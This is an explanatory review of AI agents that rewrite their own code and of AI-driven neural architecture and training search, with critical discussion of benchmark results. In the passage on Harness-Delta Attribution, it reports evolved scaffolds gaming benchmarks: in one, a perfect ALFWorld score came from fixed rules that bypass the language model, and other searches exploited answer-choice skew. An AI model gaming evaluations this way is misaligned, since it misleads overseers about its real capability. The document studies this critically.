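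In one round, for example, one variant reported when a command failed but got stuck on very long outputs, while another could read long outputs but did not report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code. A system that kept only the better variant would have lost one of these abilities.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two systems used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches, while ELITE was given no results. The researchers then tested the final agents on those 60 tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks, which none of the systems had used.

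| | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain of almost 27 points on the tasks that guided its search disappeared on the other two benchmarks. Selection error probably explains some of this, but perhaps not most of it, because ELITE gained nearly as much on the same 60 tasks without using them to guide its search. The Darwin Gödel Machine may have made real improvements that suited only that kind of task. Testing it on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Pro would have helped separate these explanations.

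ELITE's advantage on the other benchmarks is promising but is based on few tasks. Its gain of 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified amounts to about five more tasks out of 50, and its gain on Polyglot to about three. If two versions disagreed on a fifth of the tasks, detecting a 9.3-point difference with the usual reliability would take about 180 shared tasks. The scores are averages of three runs with similar results, but all three used the same tasks, so their agreement does not show that the gains would hold on different ones.

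Two further experiments support the basic result. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE gained 8.7 and 11.3 points on the same two held-out benchmarks. With Claude Opus 5.5 and a more established starting agent, it gained eight and six points. So a coding agent can probably improve itself without seeing how its variants score. But with Qwen, the two score-guided systems also gained six points each on SWE-bench Verified, so gains made using scores can transfer too.

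The evidence that reading code is better than scoring is much weaker. Ren and colleagues also tried a version that tested all seven variants on 30 tasks each round and kept the highest scorer. It averaged 74.6% across the three benchmarks, 1.5 points below ELITE's 76.1%, but they ran the scoring version only once. The clearest advantage of avoiding scores is that it saves time and money. ELITE's search took about five hours and $8, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's took 43 hours and $45, although the time difference depends partly on how many processes each system ran at once.

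ELITE also depends on testing more than the phrase "evaluation-free" suggests. When the researchers removed the pass-or-fail checks, the average score fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks establish that a new version runs, while the language model judges whether its changes are useful. This division probably works best when the faults are visible in the code. For example, the starting agent could edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, which an experienced programmer would notice without running any tasks.

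In the run the researchers examined most closely, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four together added only five points, and two of them made the agent worse. ELITE could not detect these declines, and the researchers found them only by running the benchmark afterwards.

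## What have AI agents that rewrite their own code achieved?

Unlike ELITE, most self-rewriting agents run a benchmark after every change. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025. Over 80 rounds of rewriting, it raised its score on a benchmark of real software faults from 20% to 50%. Later systems choose more carefully which agents to build on, or let the agents rewrite more of themselves. Scores have risen across these systems, but part of the rise may come from extra attempts, familiar test problems or a weak starting agent.

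### Two forerunners

In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a fixed meta agent writes a task agent, tests it on a benchmark, and uses the results to write the next one. STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer) also updates its meta agent, scoring it by the quality of the solutions it generates. Zhang and colleagues objected that the skills such a system is tested on are not always those it needs to rewrite itself.

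They avoided this mismatch by using coding for both the task and the self-modification. Their agent repairs software and is itself software, so getting better at repairs should also make it better at modifying itself. They acknowledge that this is an assumption.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool that runs commands and another that views or overwrites whole files. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see. Each round has four steps:

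1. The system picks a parent from its archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has.
2. Following a fixed procedure, the parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature, written up as a coding task.
3. The parent carries out the task on its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the staged tests described earlier. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low. Otherwise the system discards it.

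To see why the number of offspring matters, suppose an agent's weight were its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scored 50% and had four offspring would have a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. An agent that scored 40% and had none would have a weight of 0.4, so it would be four times as likely to become the next parent. The real formula differs in detail, but it also favours good agents that have few offspring.

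Keeping weaker agents turned out to be useful. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both, along with their descendants, including the best agent.

### What the search found

After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked for solvability. The strongest agents were tested on 200 tasks. With that many tasks, luck typically moves a score by about 3.5 points, so it can't explain a gain of 30. The other run used Polyglot, a collection of exercises in several programming languages, and raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

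A programmer might have suggested many of the changes. The new editing tool could show a chosen range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. Some agents tried a task several times and had a language model pick the best solution. Others looked at their earlier attempts before making a new one.

Zhang and colleagues then put other language models into the starting scaffold and the best evolved one, and tested them on 200 SWE-bench tasks.

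| Language model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improvements therefore don't depend on one model's quirks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting both models.

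The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the one evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent. Luck could explain a difference that small on a couple of hundred tasks.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. These flaws affect both the starting agent and its descendants, so they probably don't account for a 30-point difference between them. But they make 50% a poor estimate of the share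 of real bugs the agent could fix.

### Did the archive and the self-modification matter?

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the starting agent made every modification, so later agents' better coding skills never improved the rewriting. It improved in the early rounds, but its gains soon tapered off. The other version had no archive and always built on its latest agent that could still edit code, so one bad change made later improvements harder to achieve. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks.

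The result with the fixed modifier is good evidence that the agents became better at modifying themselves. This may simply be because an agent that can replace one line of a file is less likely to damage its own code than one that has to rewrite the whole file.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes a later search on another task, which the researchers planned to run for 300 generations but stopped after 72 because they saw no further meaningful gains.

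### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent with a high score may still have a design that is hard to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) therefore chooses parents by how well their descendants do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system adds up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants. It then draws a random number for each agent, usually close to that family's success rate, and the agent with the highest number becomes the next parent. The numbers vary more for families with few results, so agents from little-tested families are still sometimes chosen.

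Suppose agents A and B have each attempted ten tasks, and each has two children that have attempted 20 tasks apiece. A solved six tasks, and its children solved ten of their 40. B solved five, and its children solved 28 of their 40. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A because its own score is higher, while the Huxley machine would favour B because B's family has solved 33 of 50 tasks and A's has solved 16.

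The Huxley machine also runs its tests one at a time. At each step it either tests an existing agent on one more task or creates a new agent, so promising agents get more tests than poor ones.

### Learning from comparisons

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu and colleagues, August 2026) chooses parents the same way the Huxley machine does but changes what an agent looks at before it edits itself. In the two older systems, each edit starts from a single failed task, which may reveal a flaw in the agent or just an oddity of the task. The Mendel machine can also show an agent its own record on two different tasks, or the record of an agent from another family that attempted the same task.

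Suppose two tasks each depend on five parts of the agent's scaffold, and two of those parts are shared. If a single fault made the agent fail both tasks, it must lie in one of the two shared parts. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that comparisons like this make an edit more likely to fix a real fault. But the proof assumes the comparison is sound, which it may not be if the two failures have separate causes.

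The Huxley and Mendel machines used the same language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same starting agent. Each search made 24 modifications and had 200 task runs, an average of eight runs per agent, which is far fewer per agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine used.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60-task subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
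| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Mendel machine's lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks and could easily be luck. Its lead on Polyglot is about nine tasks, and its agent later solved 93.3% of the full set of 225 exercises. The last two rows matter more because neither search had used those benchmarks. Most of the Huxley machine's large gain on Polyglot did not carry over to them, while the Mendel machine still gained 10 and 13 points.

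Liu and colleagues' results call for caution because runs of the same system may differ by several points. When they removed the comparison between families as a check, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below the Huxley machine's. That version could still compare an agent's results across tasks, so it should have done at least as well as Huxley. They acknowledge that cost limited how many runs they could make.

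Much of that cost comes from testing. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, use a language model to compare proposed changes in pairs and run full tests only on the most promising. They report higher scores on the full Polyglot benchmark than earlier searches achieved, with less money and computing time.

### Letting agents rewrite the rewriting procedure

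In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a procedure turns test logs into an instruction for the next change. People designed this procedure for coding, and the agents could not edit it. In a subject such as poetry, an agent might become a better writer without getting better at changing its own code.

*Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in November, removes this restriction, because its meta agent can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. At first the task agent just passes the problem to a language model and returns the model's reply. The meta agent gets the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and may change anything.

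Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the system five times and reported the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. In a single run of 100 rounds, they also gave the system two tasks outside ordinary coding. In one, the agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote the formulas, called reward functions, that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour as it learns to move.

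| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. An agent that guessed at random in the right format would probably have scored about 0.5. This follows from one agent's note about an earlier version, which recognised 38% of accepted papers and 88% of rejected ones and was right 63% of the time overall. Those figures are consistent only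 if about half the papers had been accepted.

The zeros for the reduced versions need the same caution, because they probably mean that most of those runs never learned to give a readable answer. They are therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed meta agent could have improved the reviewing itself. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison because it had solved the format problem. Hyperagents scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant on either task.

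The robot result is a better test of whether the skill carries over to a new problem. During the search, the agent wrote rewards for walking forward, and in the final test it had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. A reward for height alone tends to make the robot stand tall and stay there. Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often did not. But the score was only 0.024 higher than with the simple reward.

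The agents also use the memory they built for themselves to try to correct their mistakes. In one note, an agent recorded that version 66 had accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen to 52%, which it attributed to an overcorrection in the previous round. The agent then wrote explicit criteria for rejection and told its reviewer to reject borderline papers.

### Does skill at improving carry over?

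A meta agent that has learned something general about making improvements should be able to help with a subject it has never seen. To test this, Zhang and colleagues applied agents evolved on paper review and robot rewards to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and measured how much it could improve a task agent in 50 rounds. They also transferred each half of the program separately.

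| Transferred from the earlier run | Gain in 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. When Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine in the same way, the gain was zero. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a self-rewriting program can learn something about making improvements that is useful in other subjects.

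The gain is less impressive than it looks because the starting task agent again scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Part of what carried over may have been the habit of checking the answer format. Zhang and colleagues credit the memory and performance tracking, but they base this on reading the code and did not test it by removing those features.

The transferred agents also went on rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. They reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for agents that started from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant, but five runs of each are too few to rule out a small advantage. The two experiments suggest that earlier experience made the search faster, since a transferred meta agent reached 0.630 in 50 rounds, but they do not show that it raised the score the search could eventually reach.

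In all these results, the language model, the set of tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues did let the agents change that rule in separate preliminary trials. They do not claim unlimited improvement.

### Would repeated attempts do as well?

A coding agent may solve more tasks after rewriting itself only because it makes more attempts at each one. If an agent had a 20% chance of solving every task, three independent attempts at each would solve 49% of them, provided there was a way to recognise a correct answer. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain from retrying is usually smaller. But the best Darwin Gödel Machine agents make several attempts, and the main comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' paper don't include the starting agent with the same number of attempts.

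In their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that, for a fair test, researchers should compare the changed agent with the unchanged one on held-out tasks under matched conditions, and report what got worse and the resources used. When an agent's code passes its tests, that shows only that one piece of software works, not that the agent has learned anything it can use on the next task.

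Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran such a test on a related system called Agentic Harness Engineering ("harness" means scaffold). They used three language models and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands in a terminal. Every method except the single attempt could make up to five attempts per task. In one setting, the agents judged their own work. In the other, they could see whether each attempt passed the task's tests, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed.

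| Method | Agents judge their own work | Agents see test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Agents did best by keeping their original scaffold and trying again, whether they judged their own work or received test results. When they judged their own work, rewriting a shared scaffold did worse than a single attempt. When they received test results, rewriting it solved 79.0% of tasks at least once in five tries, but the single-attempt score was only 69.7%, so most of the gain came from the repeated tries.

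This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of self-modification, because repeated attempts use extra computing on every new task, while an improved scaffold can be reused without another search. Suppose a search uses 5,000 task runs and replaces four extra attempts per task. After 1,250 tasks, the search would have saved as much computing as it used, provided the new scaffold did as well as the repeated attempts and used no more computing per task than the old one.

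That argument depends on the improvements carrying over to new tasks, which Wang and colleagues also tested. They evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using another ten, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after, which gives no evidence that the scaffolds had improved in general. With so few test tasks, though, they could easily have missed a gain of a few points. They also allowed far fewer rounds than the 80 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a longer search might have found better scaffolds.

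### Where the gains come from

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide an evolved scaffold's gain into three parts. They give the original scaffold as much computing as the evolved one uses and see how much of the gain this reproduces. They also disable any shortcuts they find in the evolved scaffold that exploit peculiarities of the benchmark, and see how far its score falls. The rest of the gain is the most that could be due to a better design. Suppose the score rose from 50% to 80%, the original scaffold reached 55% with extra computing, and the evolved scaffold fell to 65% without its shortcuts. Extra computing would account for five points of the gain and shortcuts for 15, leaving at most ten for better design.

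Ding and colleagues applied this method to 25 combinations of search system, language model and benchmark. The search systems were related to the Gödel machines but did not include them. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain, extra computing for 14%, and better design for at most the remaining 32%.

The most extreme case involved ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a simulated home. A scaffold for a very small language model grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and reached a perfect score. But the finished program never used the language model. It followed fixed rules and used a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object. On a mathematics benchmark, several searches found that one answer choice was correct unusually often.

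The results were better on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to the Gödel machines' own work. In the five cases with a significant gain there, between 54% and 100% of the gain remained after both checks. But two of those five evolved scaffolds did worse than the original on held-out tasks, so scaffolds still need to be tested on new problems even after known shortcuts are removed.

*DarwinX* (2026) argues that extra computing can be part of a better design. Its evolved scaffold scored 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.5, while a standard scaffold scored 78.0% with the same model set to work harder. The evolved scaffold used about four times as much text on the six tasks it newly solved, but the number of steps barely changed on the 69 tasks that the starting scaffold could already solve. Knowing when to keep working is a useful skill, but this comparison doesn't answer Wang and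 colleagues' objection, because the standard scaffold was a different program from the starting scaffold and did not get repeated attempts. *RRSI* (2026), which describes another scaffold search, acknowledges that every evolved scaffold in one set of its tests used more computing than the original, and that the extra computing produced part of the gain.

### Where rewriting beats retrying

Wang and colleagues found tasks where rewriting a scaffold worked better than trying again. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the player has to work out. An agent's score depends on how few moves it takes to finish a game compared with people. Wang and colleagues allowed every version 2,000 actions. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could only revise its play averaged 43.3 out of 100 on the 25 public games, while one that could also rewrite its scaffold averaged 77.5. With GPT-5.6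 Terra, the scores were 21.1 and 38.2.

The agents wrote tools for themselves, such as one that compared successive images to find what a move had changed. Agents that could edit only their memory scored lower, averaging 59.3 and 25.9, so the tools helped. The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games, with 12 hours for each, at 13% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4.

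Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons. Models already do well on Terminal-Bench with little more than a command line, so a new scaffold can add little. The games are harder, depend more on specialised tools and give detailed feedback after every move. Each agent also adapted to the game it was playing and did not have to produce a scaffold that worked for others. A mind that rewrites itself for one long problem may therefore gain more than one that looks for a design that suits every problem.

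### Would a human-designed scaffold do as well?

On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. On Polyglot, it far outperformed Aider, an agent that people had developed for more than a year and tested on that benchmark. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it fell short of the best closed-source systems.

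In October 2024, Anthropic reported that the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified. Its scaffold also had only a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, but Anthropic's engineers had designed them more carefully. The test sets differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, the two-week search seems to have produced an agent that performed about as well as one with a simple scaffold that people had already designed. The search did this without anyone telling it which changes to make, which is an achievement, but much of the 30-point gain came from repairing a deliberately basic starting agent.

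Starting from a good human design is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues gave Hyperagents a meta agent from an earlier run and ProofAutoGrader, a program for grading mathematics. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the average size of the grading errors hardly changed. This improved on expert work, but the gain was far smaller than those from a starting score of zero.

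According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco AI's system of that name spent eight days rewriting its own research agent and then beat a scaffold that experts had tuned by hand for two years. The company calls its result the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. But beating a hand-tuned scaffold doesn't by itself show that each improvement made the next one easier to find.

### What happened when other teams ran these systems

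Rival teams have run the older systems to compare them with their own. The results are useful evidence, although these teams have little reason to get the best out of the older systems. Liu and colleagues found that the Huxley machine gained 27 points on Polyglot but only five on SWE-bench Verified. In Ren and colleagues' comparison with ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains did not carry over to two other benchmarks.

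That result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose SWE-bench agent doubled its starting score on Polyglot. The results may differ because the agents started at different levels. Zhang and colleagues' first agent solved 14% of the Polyglot exercises, so almost any sensible repair to its tools would have helped on any benchmark. Ren and colleagues' first agent used a newer language model and already solved 64%. Once the obvious faults are gone, a search may find little except changes that suit its own test problems. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found no gain when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote its own scaffold for SWE-bench Verified.

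## Can an AI system redesign the network it runs on?

The agents described so far rewrote their scaffolds and left the language model frozen. Rewriting the model is much harder. An agent can make itself double-check its answers by adding a few lines to its scaffold, and it can run the result within minutes. In the language model, the same behavior would depend on an unknown combination of billions of weights, which nobody can edit line by line.

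A new architecture also makes many of the old weights useless, because each layer of a network learns to work with the numbers its neighbours produce. If an engineer widens every layer from 2,048 numbers to 3,072, the old weights don't fit the new layers. She can sometimes add a part that doesn't change the network's output at first and then train it, but a fair comparison between two architectures usually requires training both from scratch.

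Each trial therefore takes a lot of computation. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used about 130 chip-hours to train each network with 1.2 billion weights and about 1,150 for each one with 3 billion. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that a trial takes a thousand times as much work on a model with 30 billion weights as on one with 124 million. It is also more practical to train a small network several times, which lets researchers see how much of a result is luck.

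Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses AI systems that could design and develop their own successors without help, and says the company has not yet built one. But AI systems have done parts of this work, including designing other, much smaller networks, improving the training of large models, and changing their own weights.

### Designing other networks

Automated network design is older than today's language models. In neural architecture search, a program assembles networks from a set of parts, trains them and keeps the best. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le (2016) trained one network to propose designs for others and tested 12,800 of them in search of a good image classifier. But in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random could do about as well as a leading search method.

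The set of designs available to a search may matter more than the search method. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary method each did best on three of six tasks. On a language task, random search reached an error rate of 0.46% after trying 160 designs from a new set, compared with 12.99% after trying 1,000 designs from an existing one. Lenat had found much the same with EURISKO when he redesigned the language for its heuristics.

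ASI-Arch, released in July 2025, has no fixed menu. Its language models write each new architecture directly as code. They were looking for better forms of linear attention. In a standard Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the network compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. Linear attention keeps a running memory of fixed size instead, so the work only doubles. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe a loop with three roles:

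1. The Researcher modifies one of the ten best designs so far, using four other designs and notes from about 100 human papers as references. Automatic checks reject designs that are faulty or too similar to earlier ones.
2. The Engineer trains a small version with 20 million weights on a billion tokens, and repairs the code if it crashes. It discards any network that predicts text suspiciously well, since the network has probably found a way to see the tokens it is supposed to predict.
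3. The Analyzer compares the result with those of closely related designs and writes notes for the next round.

A design's score gives equal weight to how well it predicts text, how well it performs on benchmarks, and how highly a language model rates qualities such as its elegance and novelty.

The search ran 1,773 experiments, and the whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Of the small networks, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and classed 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights.

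The gains at that size were small. The best design averaged 52.0% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Its lead over DeltaNet is almost three times Mamba2's, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, but still less than one percentage point. The weakest of the five beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points, which luck could easily explain. When Zhao and colleagues trained a baseline of similar size from three different random starts, its average on another set of benchmarks typically varied by about 0.2 points. By that rough standard, the best design's lead is probably real, although choosing the best of five exaggerates it somewhat.

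During training, the new designs also processed text 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every network on the same amount of text, which favours slower designs. In the time the new networks took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text.

The claim of novelty is also weaker than it first seemed. The paper's original title was *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the program that astonished Go experts with an unexpected move in 2016. *asi arch does this hold up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the winning designs were piles of familiar parts. The forum's moderators rejected the post for low quality, but Xu and colleagues' own figures support it. They had a language model trace the ideas in the 105 best designs, and it attributed 49% to human papers, 45% to the system's earlier experiments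 and 7% to original thinking. The designs aren't worthless, since human engineers also mostly recombine existing parts, but they aren't surprising in the way AlphaGo's move was.

The number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that more computing reliably produces more discoveries. It also means that the system's accumulated notes did not make it noticeably faster at finding successful designs. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same totals of 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it probably describes the same search and should not count as a second success.

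People chose the problem, the baseline, the benchmarks and the scoring formula, and prepared the notes from the literature. Preparing the notes, at least, seems easy to automate. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 do it, a shorter search did about as well.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. Their system has 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile describing a different scientific field, such as dynamical systems. The agents had 80 rounds to improve on a baseline, the newer human design Gated DeltaNet-2, in networks with about 150 million weights. Every network got the same amount of computing, so slower designs trained on less text, and the system rejected any design that took at least 20% longer per training step than the baseline. The best design adds a second,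 simpler memory to the baseline's. In a network with 1.3 billion weights, it beat the baseline on every kind of test in the paper, from predicting text to retrieving facts from long passages.

This is better evidence that AI systems can improve a network's architecture. But GPT-6 Astra improved a different, far smaller network, and the search did not change the one it runs on.

### Do small networks predict large ones?

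A large model would have to rely mostly on experiments with small networks to redesign itself. Zhao and colleagues tested how far such experiments can be trusted. They trained a standard Transformer with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions, most based on changes published as improvements. After allowing for the number of comparisons, only two beat the standard version and five were clearly worse.

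They then tried 12 of the modified versions with 3 billion weights. Three failed to train, including one of the two winners, which broke down in all three attempts. The other nine still helped or hurt as they had before, but the seven that helped ranked in a very different order. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.27, which with only seven designs is little different from no relationship.

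A mind can use a small test to learn which changes to avoid, but the test is a poor guide to which good change is best. That finding comes from a size increase of only two and a half times. ASI-Arch went from 20 million weights to 1.3 billion, a 65-fold increase, though it retested its winners along the way.

Measurements that take little compute can be misleading, just as small networks can. One modification made a network only 2.4% worse at predicting text, but its average benchmark score fell by 16 percentage points. A search that measured only prediction would have rated the change as nearly harmless.

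Small tests can also underrate a good idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced in language models. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A search confined to tiny networks would have revealed only part of the advantage. Later improvements to the Transformer seemed to help about equally at every size, so small tests may mainly underrate the rare changes that matter most.

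Anthropic found a similar gap with a training method. In an experiment published in April 2026, its Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share it recovered of the difference in performance between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% after a total of 800 hours of work. But the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses.

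### Improving the training of large models

An AI system can avoid the problem of scale by speeding up its training instead of changing its architecture. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, then runs and scores each new version. One program it worked on divides large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in training, into pieces that suit Google's chips. Google DeepMind reported that the new code ran this operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the operation took about a twentieth of the training time.

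One per cent is a small gain, but it applies to the real training of a leading model. Gemini helped to speed up the training of its own successors. Testing the change did not require training a new model. The code does the same multiplication as before, so a tester only has to check its answers and time it. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer contributes before the search by giving AlphaEvolve instructions, a first version of the code and a program for scoring the results.

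Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

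These are the company's own figures, and they don't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's training runs 52 times as fast. The starting code evidently left much room for improvement, while engineers have spent years optimising the code that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better indication of the gain from one such improvement in practice. Anthropic's test still shows how quickly Claude's skill at this kind of work has grown, since the task stayed the same. Anthropic's staff set the goal and wrote the checks for the task.

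Shi and colleagues at Amazon went beyond speed and let agents change how a large model learns. Their system worked on post-training, the stage that teaches a model particular skills after it has learned to predict text. The model was a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with 30 billion weights, and the task was a public competition in solving logic puzzles. In each round, seven agents tried different changes to the training data or settings, while an eighth reran the baseline to measure how much results varied by chance. A meta agent then read the results and decided what to try next.

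| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The system finished eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader. In round 3, the agents raised the internal score by nine points, mainly by training the model on equations, its weakest subject, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. The meta agent therefore told the next agents to look for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

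This was a sensible response to Goodhart's law, but a further one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence that the new policy worked. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard a held-out test, but the meta agent used it to guide each round, so the final score may be slightly inflated. They later ran the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. They had no human result to compare it with, so they claim only that it finished the job.

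People built and checked the entire workspace, including the training code and the tests, and wrote rules that the meta agent could not change. They had also abandoned an earlier design in which specialised agents passed unfinished work to one another. The agents did not change the model's architecture or improve themselves. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, argues that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. He is right that these agents still depended on people for most of that. But better hardware is not essential, because AlphaEvolve got more out of the chips Google already had.

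### Changing its own weights

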